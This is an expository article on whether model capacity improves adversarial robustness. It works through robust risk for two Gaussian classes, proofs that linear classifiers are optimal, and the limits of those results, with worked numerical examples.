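# Does Model Capacity Help Adversarial Robustness? Linear and Deep Classifiers on Gaussian Data

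## What does it mean for model capacity to help robustness?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as a program that labels a handwritten digit "3" or "7". It is adversarially robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to the input do not cause it to make mistakes. Most classifiers trained in the ordinary way are not robust. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a simple classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and it mislabeled 1.6% of images. They then shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, lightening or darkening each one depending on which made a mistake more likely. The error rate rose to 99%, although a person can still read digits altered by that much.

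Their classifier was linear: it added up the pixels with fixed weights and compared the total with a threshold. A deep neural network, which passes the input through many layers of simple units, can represent far more complicated rules. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this mattered because a linear model cannot hold its output constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs, whereas a big enough network can. Experiments on images seemed to support this view. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that networks needed to be much larger to withstand attack than to classify unaltered images. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, however, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) derived the best possible robust classifier for two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds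 of data. It was linear, and more complicated rules brought no clear benefit.

These findings do not contradict each other, because "does capacity help?" is really several questions. Pulling them apart takes a few definitions.

### Risk, radius and norm

The standard risk of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels an unaltered input. Its robust risk is the probability that some allowed perturbation of the input makes its label wrong. For a classifier f, an input x and a true label y:

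R_std(f) = P( f(x) ≠ y )

R_rob(f, ε) = P( f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

The perturbation radius ε is the largest change the adversary may make. The adversary may also leave the input unchanged (δ = 0), so robust risk is never below standard risk, and the two are equal at ε = 0.

Suppose a classifier on the real line predicts "+" to the right of 0 and "−" to the left, and the adversary can move each input by up to ε = 0.5. An input at 0.3 with true label + is classified correctly, but the adversary can move it to −0.2, so it counts as a robust error. An input at 0.7 with the same label does not, because the adversary can move it no further left than 0.2. Robust risk therefore includes every misclassified input and every correctly classified one within ε of the boundary.

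With more than one coordinate, the size of a change depends on the norm. An ℓ2 adversary is limited in the Euclidean length of the change, an ℓ∞ adversary in how much each coordinate changes, and an ℓ0 adversary in how many coordinates change. The difference between norms is large in high dimensions. For example, shifting each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit by 0.25 is a change of size 0.25 in ℓ∞ but 7 in ℓ2.

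The definition of robust risk holds y fixed while the input moves. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) objects that the true label may change inside the radius, in which case a classifier is right to change its answer. The paper proposes counting only perturbations that leave the answer of some reference classifier, such as a human viewer, unchanged. If the reference is the most accurate classifier possible, this version of the risk never conflicts with accuracy. The Gaussian literature mostly keeps the label fixed. That choice matters because Gaussian classes overlap and the more likely label does change within a short distance.

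### Decision regions and capacity

A decision region is the set of inputs to which a classifier assigns the same label. A linear classifier computes sign(w·x − c) for some weights w and threshold c, so its two regions are half-spaces separated by a flat boundary. In one dimension, that boundary is a single point. A nonlinear classifier might assign "+" between −1 and 1 and "−" everywhere else, or switch labels a hundred times along the line.

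A model family's capacity is the range of decision regions it can represent. Baldi's *On Neuronal Capacity* defines it as the logarithm of the number of functions a model can implement. For example, one cut, with a free choice of which side is "+", can label ten fixed points on a line in 20 ways, which is a capacity of 4.3 in base-2 logarithms. Unlimited cuts can produce all 1,024 labellings, which is a capacity of 10.

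People who train networks usually measure capacity by the number of parameters, the width or the depth, which are loose proxies for the range of functions a network can represent. *GRAPE* (2026), a paper on training compact robust networks, states that capacity is "not a one-dimensional concept" and cites earlier work in which shrinking the last stage of a network sometimes made it more robust.

An extra cut lets the classifier follow the data more closely, but it also creates a new strip, extending ε on each side of the cut, where the adversary can push inputs across. Whether more capacity improves robustness depends on how much data lies in those strips.

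### Two Gaussian clouds

The standard test case is the two-Gaussian model. Each label is + with probability π and − otherwise. The input comes from a Gaussian centred at +μ if the label is + and at −μ if it is −, with independent noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. In one dimension with μ = 1, this gives two bell curves, centred at 1 and −1, that overlap considerably around 0.

The Bayes classifier is the one with the lowest possible standard risk for a known distribution. Finding it is easy because each input can be handled separately: at each x, pick the label for which class share times density is larger. Here that means answering "+" when

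π · exp(−‖x − μ‖²/2) > (1 − π) · exp(−‖x + μ‖²/2).

Taking logarithms cancels the ‖x‖² terms and leaves x·μ > ½ ln((1 − π)/π). This boundary is flat, so the Bayes classifier is linear. In one dimension, with μ = 1 and equal class shares, the threshold is 0 and the standard risk is Φ(−1), or 0.159. If only a fifth of inputs are positive, the threshold moves right to 0.69. The quadratic terms cancel only because the two classes have the same covariance. For any shared covariance Σ, the Bayes classifier is linear with weights Σ⁻¹μ, a known result that *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) restates.

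Now add the adversary, starting on the line with a cut at c. A positive input is a robust error if it lies below c + ε, which has probability Φ(c + ε − μ). A negative input is a robust error if it lies above c − ε, which has probability Φ(ε − c − μ). Weighting by class share gives

R_rob = π Φ(ε − (μ − c)) + (1 − π) Φ(ε − (μ + c)).

The two class means are at distances μ − c and μ + c from the boundary, and the adversary shortens each distance by ε. With μ = 1 and c = 0, robust risk is 0.159 at ε = 0, 0.309 at ε = 0.5 and 0.5 at ε = 1, which is no better than chance.

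The same argument works in any dimension. Scale w to Euclidean length 1. Then w·x is itself Gaussian with variance 1 and mean ±w·μ, so the problem collapses to the line. All that remains is how far the adversary can move w·x. An ℓ2 adversary can move it by ε, by pushing straight at the boundary. An ℓ∞ adversary changes every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign and so moves it by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_p|), where p is the number of coordinates. Both are cases of ε‖w‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the so-called dual norm. Dobriban and colleagues give the general formula, which in this notation reads

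R_rob = π Φ(ε‖w‖∗ + c − w·μ) + (1 − π) Φ(ε‖w‖∗ − c − w·μ).

The effect of an attack depends on the norm that limits it. Suppose there are 100 coordinates, each with mean ±0.3, equal class shares, c = 0 and equal weights of 0.1. Then w·μ = 3 and the standard risk is about 0.13%. An ℓ2 adversary with ε = 0.2 raises the risk only to 0.26%. An ℓ∞ adversary with the same ε moves w·x by 2 and raises the risk to 16%. Many tiny changes, all lined up with the weights, add up to one large change in the output, which is the mechanism Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for the collapse on 3s and 7s.

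### What Gaussian data offer and what they leave out

The two-Gaussian model is attractive because the robust risk of a linear classifier has an exact, one-line formula. For neural networks, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) points out that computing the exact share of inputs that stay correctly classified under every allowed perturbation is NP-hard in general, so experimenters use particular attacks or conservative guarantees instead. Statisticians also know the two-Gaussian model well as discriminant analysis, and *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) describes it as simple but instructive.

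Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, call the simplicity of the two-Gaussian model a strength. If robust learning is hard on two Gaussians, it is at least as hard on any richer class of data that can imitate them. This is a good argument for results about difficulty, but it doesn't support the claim that capacity is useless, because richer data may well contain structure that only a nonlinear classifier can exploit.

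Gaussian clouds overlap, so every classifier makes some mistakes even without an adversary, but classes in real image datasets appear to be well separated. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled images in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest such pair of training images was 0.212 apart, while the usual attack radius is 0.031. The other three datasets were also separated by more than twice the attack radius, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. When classes lie at least 2r apart, labelling each input by the nearest class gives zero robust risk at any radius below r. The boundary of that classifier follows the shape of the classes, so it is generally not linear. The measurements cover finite samples and cannot prove that the underlying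 classes never come closer, but they suggest that two overlapping clouds are a poor model of CIFAR-10.

### Why robust risk cannot be minimised point by point

The Bayes classifier was derived by choosing the best label for each input separately. Robust risk cannot be minimized this way, because whether the classifier is robust at x depends on its labels at every point within ε of x. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the problem with three classes on a line, centred at −μ, 0 and μ, with proportions 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35.

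With μ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the middle class's share times its density at x = 0 is 0.30 × φ(0) ≈ 0.120, compared with 0.35 × φ(1) ≈ 0.085 for each outer class. The Bayes classifier therefore assigns x = 0 to the middle class, along with every point between about −0.35 and 0.35. A cruder classifier never predicts the middle class and splits the line at 0.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Robust risk at ε = 0.1 |
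|---|---|---|
| Bayes, three regions | 0.398 | 0.445 |
| Middle class dropped, two regions | 0.411 | 0.429 |

A classifier that never predicts the middle class misclassifies all of that class's members, which contributes 0.30 to its standard risk. It still has lower robust risk than the Bayes classifier. The adversary adds 0.046 to the risk of the Bayes classifier, which has two decision boundaries where data are dense, but only 0.018 to the risk of the simpler classifier, which has one boundary. Predicting "middle" at x = 0 is best for standard risk, but it is part of what makes the Bayes classifier the less robust of the two. Finding the optimal robust classifier, the one with the lowest possible robust risk, therefore requires reasoning about whole regions and their boundaries.

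### Three senses of "capacity helps"

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are so easy to fool: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one is computationally intractable even with enough data, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. For capacity, the last two can be combined, which leaves three questions.

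**Does a better classifier exist?** When the distribution is fully known, capacity helps if a richer family contains a classifier with lower robust risk than the best linear one. If the richer family includes all the linear classifiers, capacity either helps or makes no difference. The result of Dobriban and colleagues on two Gaussians answers only this question.

Greater model capacity can make a robust classifier harder or easier to learn from limited data. A richer family of classifiers has more candidates to rule out, but it may also contain one that suits the data and can be learned from few examples. Prach and Lampert constructed a case in which a robust classifier exists but can't be learned from few examples. Each input has many coordinates equal to ±1 and one tiny coordinate whose sign is the label. A linear classifier that reads the tiny coordinate is perfectly accurate, but the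 adversary can erase that coordinate. The large coordinates also determine the label, through an arbitrary pattern, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. To learn the pattern, however, a learner must see a sizeable share of all the combinations of large coordinates, and the number of combinations doubles with each added coordinate. With too few examples, every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy over the possible patterns, whatever the capacity of its model.

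Training may fail to find a good robust classifier even when one exists and there is enough data to learn it. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any function does not guarantee that training will find the right one. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which a modest number of examples is enough for robust learning in principle, but no efficient algorithm of a broad type (one that works from statistical averages over the data) can learn a robust classifier. A larger network might also train more easily for reasons unrelated to the shape of the best decision regions.

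A larger network can represent more, generalises differently from the same finite dataset, and changes how the training procedure behaves. If robust accuracy rises when a network is enlarged, we cannot tell from the gain alone which of these differences was responsible.

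## Can any classifier beat a linear one on two Gaussian classes?

No classifier has lower robust risk than the best linear one if each class is a single Gaussian, the two classes have the same covariance, and the adversary works within an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ radius. This doesn't follow simply from the Bayes classifier being linear for such data, because choosing the best label point by point does not minimise robust risk. Without further proof, a deep network might conceivably bend its boundary so that less of the data lies within the adversary's reach.

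Two proofs show that no classifier can beat a linear one on two Gaussian classes. One replaces the adversary with a much cruder one and shows that it still causes enough errors to establish the result. The other shows that a flat boundary leaves less data within the adversary's reach than a boundary of any other shape.

### The theorem

Theorem 4.1 of Dobriban and colleagues covers the two-Gaussian model with noise variance 1, any class share π and an ℓ2 adversary whose radius ε is smaller than ‖μ‖, the Euclidean length of μ. Write q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is 0 when the classes are equally common and positive when the positive class is the rarer one. Then an optimal robust classifier answers "+" when

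(1 − ε/‖μ‖) x·μ > q/2.

This is the ordinary Bayes rule with μ shortened by ε. The lowest possible robust risk is also a Bayes risk, namely that of two Gaussians whose means have length m = ‖μ‖ − ε instead of ‖μ‖:

R_rob = π Φ(q/(2m) − m) + (1 − π) Φ(−q/(2m) − m).

With equal class shares, q is 0 and the formula simplifies to Φ(ε − ‖μ‖). For a mean of length 1, the lowest robust risk is 0.159 at ε = 0, 0.184 at ε = 0.1 and 0.309 at ε = 0.5. A cut at 0 on the line achieves these risks, and the theorem shows that no other classifier, with any number of cuts or any curved boundary, does better.

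The number of coordinates does not appear in the formula. Against an ℓ2 adversary, two Gaussian classes in 784 dimensions with ‖μ‖ = 1 are exactly as hard to classify robustly as two in one dimension with μ = 1.

The adversary's effect is more striking when the classes have unequal shares. Suppose a fifth of inputs are positive, ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5. On the line, the best cut moves from 0.69 to 1.39, which puts robustness and accuracy in conflict, and the lowest robust risk is 0.186. A classifier that always answers "−" has a robust risk of 0.2, so using the input reduces the robust risk by at most 0.014.

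### An adversary who ignores the classifier

The shorter proof considers an adversary that ignores the classifier. It picks one vector z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, subtracts it from every positive input and adds it to every negative input. This moves the mean of the positive class from μ to μ − z and the mean of the negative class from −μ to −(μ − z). Nothing else about the data changes, so the result is another two-Gaussian problem with the means closer together.

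For any classifier f, this gives a chain of two inequalities:

robust risk of f ≥ error of f on the shifted clouds ≥ Bayes risk of the shifted clouds.

The left inequality holds because the fixed shift is one of the attacks that robust risk allows. The right one holds because no classifier beats the Bayes classifier. The bound applies to a network of any size, and it would still apply if the adversary announced z in advance, because the two classes would still overlap.

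The bound is best when the adversary moves the two Gaussians as close together as possible. With an ℓ2 radius of ε, this happens at z = εμ/‖μ‖. The shifted means then have length ‖μ‖ − ε, and the Bayes risk for the shifted Gaussians is the formula in the theorem.

The Bayes rule for the shifted Gaussians achieves the bound. It is linear, with weights along μ, and the worst attack on a linear classifier moves every member of a class by ε straight toward the boundary. That shift is −z for the positive class and +z for the negative class, which is what the crude adversary already does. No attack on this classifier is more harmful, so both inequalities become equalities.

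A nonlinear example shows where the slack comes from. Suppose the classes have equal shares on the line, with μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, and a classifier labels points between 0 and 3 as "+" and all others as "−". The cut at 3 raises its error on the shifted clouds to 0.312, slightly above the minimum of 0.309. Its robust risk is higher, at 0.342, because an adversary can choose a direction for each input. An adversary would push a positive input at 2.7 to the right, over the cut at 3, while the fixed shift moves it to the left, where it is still classified correctly.

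The same argument shows that nothing ties with the linear classifier. The shifted clouds cover the whole space, and the Bayes classifier is indifferent between labels only on the boundary itself. A classifier that disagrees with the linear one on any set of positive probability therefore has strictly higher risk on the shifted clouds, and so strictly higher robust risk. (How much higher is a separate matter.)

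If ε is at least ‖μ‖, the adversary can choose z = μ and make the two Gaussians coincide. The best classifier then always predicts the more common class.

### Matching inputs that the adversary can confuse

The fixed shift is a special case of a more general method. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved a theorem for any two equally common classes, Gaussian or not.

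If the adversary can move a positive input and a negative input to the same point, every classifier must fail on at least one of them, because it gives that point only one label. Suppose every positive input is matched with a negative one, and the adversary can move both inputs to the same point in a share s of the pairs. At least half the inputs in those pairs are then robust errors, so every classifier has a robust risk of at least s/2.

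A better matching gives a better bound. Finding the best one is an optimal transport problem, in which the aim is to rearrange one distribution into another as cheaply as possible. Here a pair costs 0 if the adversary can confuse its members and 1 if not. Theorem 1 of Bhagoji and colleagues establishes that the best such bound is exact. Writing C for the lowest achievable average cost,

lowest robust risk over all classifiers = (1 − C)/2.

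The theorem holds under mild technical conditions on the space and on the sets of allowed changes. For finitely many points, it is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem about matchings in graphs.

For example, suppose there are three positive points at 0.2, 1 and 3, three negative points at −0.2, −1 and −3, and ε = 0.5. The adversary can confuse a positive and a negative point if they are at most 1 apart, which is true only of 0.2 and −0.2. Any matching therefore has at most one confusable pair, so the lowest robust risk should be 1/6. The obvious cut at 0 has a robust risk of 1/3 because it leaves both 0.2 and −0.2 exposed. A cut at 0.4 misclassifies the positive point at 0.2 but protects the other five, so its robust risk is 1/6.

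Bhagoji and colleagues shift the two Gaussians towards each other and pair inputs wherever the shifted distributions overlap. With μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a positive input at 0.7 and a negative input at −0.3 both shift to 0.2, so they can be paired. The shifted distributions are centred at 0.5 and −0.5 and share 61.7% of their mass. Half of that is 0.309, the same number as before.

Any matching gives a lower bound on the risk of every classifier, and any classifier's risk is an upper bound on the lowest possible risk. Here the lower bound from the shifted matching equals the linear classifier's risk, so the linear classifier is optimal and no other way of pairing the two clouds can give a better bound.

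### Correlated noise and other norms

So far the noise has been equally strong in every direction and the adversary's changes have been bounded in ℓ2 norm, but neither restriction is necessary. Bhagoji and colleagues let the two classes share any covariance Σ and let the adversary choose its change from any set K that is closed, convex and symmetric about zero and includes some movement in every direction, such as an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball.

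They split the mean into two parts, μ = y + z. The adversary cancels z, which must lie in K, and y is the signal left for the classifier. What matters is how long y is relative to the noise, so the adversary solves a convex optimisation problem:

minimise α = √( (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z) ) over all z in K.

When the two classes are equally likely, no classifier has lower robust risk than the best linear one. The lowest robust risk is Φ(−α), with α at its minimum, and a linear classifier with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) achieves it.

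The lower bound comes from the fixed shift, as before. Because z minimises α, no allowed change z′ can have w·z′ > w·z. Otherwise the adversary could move z slightly towards z′, stay inside K (because K is convex) and make α smaller. The worst attack on this linear classifier is therefore also the fixed shift, so the classifier attains the lower bound. Bhagoji and colleagues reach the same conclusion through convex duality.

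For an ℓ2 adversary there is nearly a closed form. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives a compact proof that the best weights are

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ,

where I is the identity matrix and τ ≥ 0 is the one number for which τ‖w‖ = ε. At ε = 0, τ is 0 and w is the ordinary Bayes direction Σ⁻¹μ. As ε grows towards ‖μ‖, τ grows without limit and w turns towards μ itself. The classifier pays less and less attention to which coordinates are noisy and more to which have large means.

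For example, suppose the two classes have means ±0.75 in one coordinate and ±4 in the other, with noise variances 0.25 and 4. The Bayes classifier weights the coordinates 3 to 1, because the first has a small signal but very little noise. An ℓ2 adversary with ε = 1 can remove that signal completely. The optimal robust classifier weights the coordinates 3 to 4 instead (here τ = 1). Under attack, the Bayes classifier misclassifies 10.8% of inputs and the robust one 5.2%, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve. The optimal robust classifier is linear, but it can differ from the Bayes classifier, which ordinary training aims for.

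The ℓ∞ case with noise variance 1 has an even simpler solution, since the adversary can treat each coordinate separately. For a coordinate with positive mean μᵢ, the best shift is

zᵢ = min(μᵢ, ε).

If a coordinate has a positive mean smaller than ε, the adversary cancels the mean completely and the classifier should give the coordinate zero weight. If the mean is larger than ε, the adversary reduces it by ε and the classifier weights the coordinate by what remains. Negative means work the same way with the signs reversed. Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding.

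In the earlier example, with 100 coordinates of mean ±0.3 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, the linear classifier with equal weights had a robust risk of 16%. Soft-thresholding the mean leaves 0.1 in each coordinate, which gives a vector of length 1, so the lowest possible robust risk is Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159. Equal weights were therefore already optimal, and a deep network could not have done better.

In other cases the choice of weights matters a great deal. Suppose there is one strong coordinate with mean ±2 and 100 weak ones with mean ±0.15, again with equal shares and ε = 0.2. Without an adversary, the weak coordinates help bring standard risk down to 0.6%. But the Bayes classifier, which uses all 101 coordinates, has a robust risk of 12.7%, and dropping the weak ones lowers this to 3.6%, the lowest value possible. Bhagoji and colleagues link such coordinates to the non-robust features described in the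 literature, which help with classification but can be erased by an adversary.

### Unequal class shares

The theorems of Bhagoji and colleagues assume that the two classes are equally common. Dobriban and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether techniques from optimal transport could handle unequal class proportions, and they developed a different proof that does. For ℓ∞ adversaries and a general mean, however, they found the best classifier for unequal proportions only among linear ones.

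The fixed shift is enough for two classes. The derivation below is new, not a theorem from either paper, but it uses only the material above.

Choose z as before, by minimising α over K, and assume that K does not contain μ, so that α is positive. The choice of z does not involve π. Shifting the classes gives Gaussians centred at ±(μ − z) with covariance Σ and shares π and 1 − π. Their Bayes classifier answers "+" when

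w·x > q/2, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z).

The class share π affects only the threshold, not the direction w. By the same chain of inequalities, no classifier has a robust risk below the Bayes risk for these shifted Gaussians.

Now use this rule on the original data and let the real adversary attack it. The hardest allowed push against w has strength w·z, as shown above, and this holds wherever the threshold lies. A positive input is a robust error when w·x − w·z ≤ q/2, which is precisely when the shifted input x − z falls on the wrong side. A negative input is a robust error when w·x + w·z > q/2 (ties have probability zero), which is precisely when x + z falls on the wrong side. The second statement uses the symmetry of K, which makes the hardest push equally strong in both directions. The robust risk of the rule is therefore equal to the Bayes risk of the shifted clouds:

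R_rob = π Φ(q/(2α) − α) + (1 − π) Φ(−q/(2α) − α).

So a linear classifier is optimal among all classifiers for any class shares, any shared covariance and any allowed set of this kind. Two checks support the derivation. With unit noise and an ℓ2 radius, α is ‖μ‖ − ε and the rule is that of Theorem 4.1. With an ℓ∞ radius, the rule is the soft-thresholding rule that Dobriban and colleagues found for linear classifiers, so their rule is also optimal when nonlinear classifiers are allowed.

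Earlier work also used this strategy. Dobriban and colleagues credit *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* with using it for two classes, and they use it themselves with unequal shares in a three-class problem where the middle class is rare.

| Result | Adversary | Shared covariance | Class shares | Best among |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues, Gaussian case | any convex symmetric set | any | equal | all classifiers |
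| Kumano | ℓ2 | any | equal | all classifiers |
| Dobriban and colleagues, Theorem 4.1 | ℓ2 | unit noise | any | all classifiers |
| Dobriban and colleagues, ℓ∞ rule | ℓ∞ | unit noise | any | linear classifiers |
| Derivation above | any convex symmetric set | any | any | all classifiers |

### Why flat boundaries expose the least data

Although the fixed shift covers a lot, the proof that Dobriban and colleagues gave for Theorem 4.1 shows more directly what is wrong with complicated decision regions. It also has a consequence that does not follow from the fixed shift.

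A classifier predicts "+" on a region S₊ and "−" on a region S₋. The adversary in effect expands S₋ by ε on all sides, so the robust risk on the positive class is the probability that a positive point falls in the expanded region. The same holds for S₊ and the negative class. A good robust classifier therefore needs error regions whose probability does not grow much when they are expanded.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a classical result about sets that have the same probability under a Gaussian with equal noise in every direction. If we expand each set by ε in Euclidean distance, half-spaces gain the least probability.

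Three sets on the line show the effect. Each has a probability of 0.159 under a standard Gaussian, and each expands by 0.5.

| Set | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Everything below −1 | 0.159 | 0.309 |
| Everything beyond ±1.41 | 0.159 | 0.363 |
| Everything within ±0.20 | 0.159 | 0.516 |

The half-line has one edge, in a region where data are sparse. The two-tailed set's edges are even further out, but it has two of them. The central interval also has two edges, both where the data are densest.

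This suggests a way to improve any classifier. We can replace S₋ with a half-line (−∞, c] that has the same probability under the positive cloud. Standard errors on positive inputs stay the same, and robust errors on them cannot increase. Replacing S₊ with a half-line [d, ∞) that has the same probability under the negative cloud does the same for negative inputs.

**The half-lines overlap.** The two replacements happened separately, so we still have to check that c is at least d. If c were smaller, the points between c and d would have no label and the half-lines would not describe a classifier.

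By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, no classifier can beat a linear one on two Gaussians with the same variance σ² and means ±μ, with μ > 0. A classifier labels some region "−", which misclassifies the positive inputs there and correctly classifies the negative ones. For a fixed error rate on positive inputs, the best region contains the points with the highest ratio of negative to positive density. This ratio is exp(−2μx/σ²), which decreases as x increases, so the best region is everything to the left of some threshold, and a linear classifier can produce it.

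The half-line (−∞, c] costs as much as S₋ did, so it must capture at least as much of the negative cloud. Writing P₋ for probability under that cloud,

P₋(x ≤ c) ≥ P₋(S₋) = 1 − P₋(S₊) = 1 − P₋(x ≥ d) = P₋(x < d).

It follows that c is at least d, so the half-lines overlap or just touch. Any cut between d and c gives a proper classifier. Ending both half-lines at the cut shrinks them, which can only lower the errors further.

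For the classifier that answered "+" only between 0 and 3, with μ = 1, the "−" region has probability 0.181 under the positive cloud, so c = 0.09. The "+" region has probability 0.159 under the negative cloud, so d is almost exactly 0. Any cut from d to c is at least as good on both classes. If the two classes are equally common, replacing this classifier with a cut at d reduces standard risk from 0.170 to 0.159 and robust risk at ε = 0.5 from 0.342 to 0.309.

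With a single cut, the adversary has the same effect as moving each class mean ε towards the other. Choosing the best cut is therefore an ordinary classification problem with means ±(μ − ε). The standard solution, Fisher's linear discriminant, puts the cut at q/(2(μ − ε)).

In more than one dimension, all half-spaces with the same probability gain the same amount of probability when expanded by the same distance, regardless of direction. The isoperimetric inequality therefore doesn't determine which direction the boundary should face. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the boundary should be perpendicular to μ, because the ratio of the class densities depends only on x·μ.

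This argument generally fails for ℓ∞ adversaries. In p dimensions, an ℓ∞ expansion moves a boundary by ε if the boundary is perpendicular to a coordinate axis, but by ε√p if it is perpendicular to the main diagonal. The slowest-growing half-spaces therefore have boundaries perpendicular to an axis, while the Neyman–Pearson lemma still gives the direction μ. The two agree when μ has only one non-zero coordinate, and Dobriban and colleagues extend their theorem from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ in that case. For any other μ, the fixed shift works better.

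### One linear classifier for both risks

The isoperimetric proof also gives a stronger result, which Dobriban and colleagues state as Lemma 4.2. For any classifier, there is a single linear classifier with weights μ whose standard and robust risks are both no higher.

The fixed-shift argument does not show this, because it treats one radius at a time. In the example with a fifth of inputs positive, ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, no classifier has a standard risk below 0.112 or a robust risk below 0.186. A linear classifier achieves each minimum, but the two classifiers have different thresholds. Taken separately, the two bounds do not rule out a nonlinear classifier that comes closer to both minima at once than any linear classifier can. That would be an advantage for capacity, and arguably the one practitioners care about most, since they usually want a model that works well with and without an attack.

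Lemma 4.2 shows that, for any network on this data, some single threshold along μ matches or beats it on both standard and adversarial risk. So if accuracy and robustness conflict, using a more flexible model does not reduce the conflict.

The construction gives slightly more than the lemma requires. The half-lines depend on the original classifier's regions but not on ε, so the same linear classifier is at least as good as the original at every radius. It is also at least as good on each class. A user who cares more about missed positives than false alarms, or who is unsure how strong the adversary will be, still has no reason to prefer a nonlinear classifier.

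### Where the result stops

These proofs work only for two classes and fail even when a third class lies on the same line. An attacker can cause errors in the middle class by moving its points left or right, and no single shift represents both attacks. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three equally common classes at −1, 0 and 1 and ε = 0.3. The best classifier with two parallel cuts has a robust risk of about 0.56, but fixed shifts cannot prove a lower bound above 0.49. They conjecture that two parallel cuts are still optimal for three classes on a line, but have proved this only in part.

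Each class must also be a single Gaussian. If a class is a mixture of several Gaussians, a fixed shift by the adversary still gives a valid lower bound, but the Bayes classifier for the shifted data need not be linear. The classes must have equal covariance too, because otherwise a curved boundary can be more accurate than any linear one even without an adversary.

The adversary's allowed changes must form a convex symmetric set. This excludes the ℓ0 adversary, who may change a few coordinates by any amount. The average of two such changes to different coordinates can alter too many coordinates, so the set is not convex. Without convexity, the step that made the linear classifier match the lower bound fails.

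Finally, the theorems assume that μ, Σ and π are known exactly. They therefore don't show how many examples a learner needs to estimate μ well enough, or whether gradient descent on a large network would find the right half-space.

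## Under small perturbations, must a good robust classifier be nearly linear?

When two Gaussian classes share a covariance, no classifier has lower robust risk than the best linear one. But training rarely reaches an exact optimum, and a network might come close to the minimum risk with decision regions very different from half-spaces. If so, linear classifiers would be only one of many good choices.

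A classifier can come close to the minimum on this data only if it agrees with a half-space on nearly all inputs. Dobriban and colleagues state a theorem to this effect for one-dimensional data. The inequality they state is too weak to prove this result when ε is small, but an earlier line of their proof is strong enough. The fixed-shift argument gives a simpler proof that works in any number of dimensions.

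### What a piece of boundary costs

Consider a classifier on the line that switches labels at the cuts t₁, t₂ and so on. Around each cut there are two strips of width ε in which the adversary can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Positive inputs are vulnerable in the strip on the "+" side of the cut, and negative inputs in the strip on the "−" side. If ε is small, the density barely changes across a strip, so the vulnerable inputs around a cut at t have a total probability of about ε p(t), where

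p(x) = π φ(x − μ) + (1 − π) φ(x + μ)

is the density of the data with both classes combined. Adding up the cuts gives

R_rob ≈ R_std + ε [p(t₁) + p(t₂) + …].

In higher dimensions the boundary is a surface, and the sum becomes an integral of the density over that surface. A piece of the boundary adds more to this integral where the data are denser.

There is also an exact version. For any data distribution and any way of measuring distance, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, proved that

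R_rob = R_std + ε × (nonlocal perimeter).

The nonlocal perimeter is the probability that an input is correctly classified and lies within ε of the boundary, divided by ε. The identity follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it turns adversarial training into a problem mathematicians already know from image analysis, where penalizing boundary length removes speckle. Recent work such as *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on this identity.

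The approximate formula is the limit of the exact one. Bungert and Stinson (2022) proved in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* that, if the class densities are continuous, the nonlocal perimeter tends to the density integrated along the boundary as ε goes to 0, using a notion of limit suited to minimisation problems. Their theorem requires a bounded domain on which the density stays above a positive constant, so it covers Gaussian data on any bounded interval but not on the whole line. For a classifier with finitely many cuts, the strip argument above is enough to establish the limit.

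The table compares the formula with exact values for four classifiers when the classes have equal shares, μ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The first is the optimal robust classifier. The next two also assign "+" to a small interval far to the left, and the last swaps the two labels close to 0.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Sum of p over the cuts | Estimated robust risk | Exact robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
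| One cut at 0 | 0.159 | 0.242 | 0.183 | 0.184 |
| Extra "+" interval from −3.2 to −2.8 | 0.170 | 0.299 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| Extra "+" interval of width 0.01 at −3 | 0.159 | 0.296 | 0.189 | 0.190 |
| Labels swapped between −0.22 and 0.22 | 0.170 | 0.726 | 0.243 | 0.244 |

The interval from −3.2 to −2.8 contains 2.2% of the negative inputs, and mislabelling them raises the standard risk by 0.011. The adversary adds another 0.006 by pushing negative inputs into the interval from both sides.

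Narrowing the interval removes most of the increase in standard risk but very little of the increase in robust risk, so an adversary can exploit an error region too small to show up in a test of accuracy. An interval of width 0.01 mislabels fewer than three inputs in 10,000, yet it raises robust risk by 0.0057, about 21 times as much as it raises standard risk.

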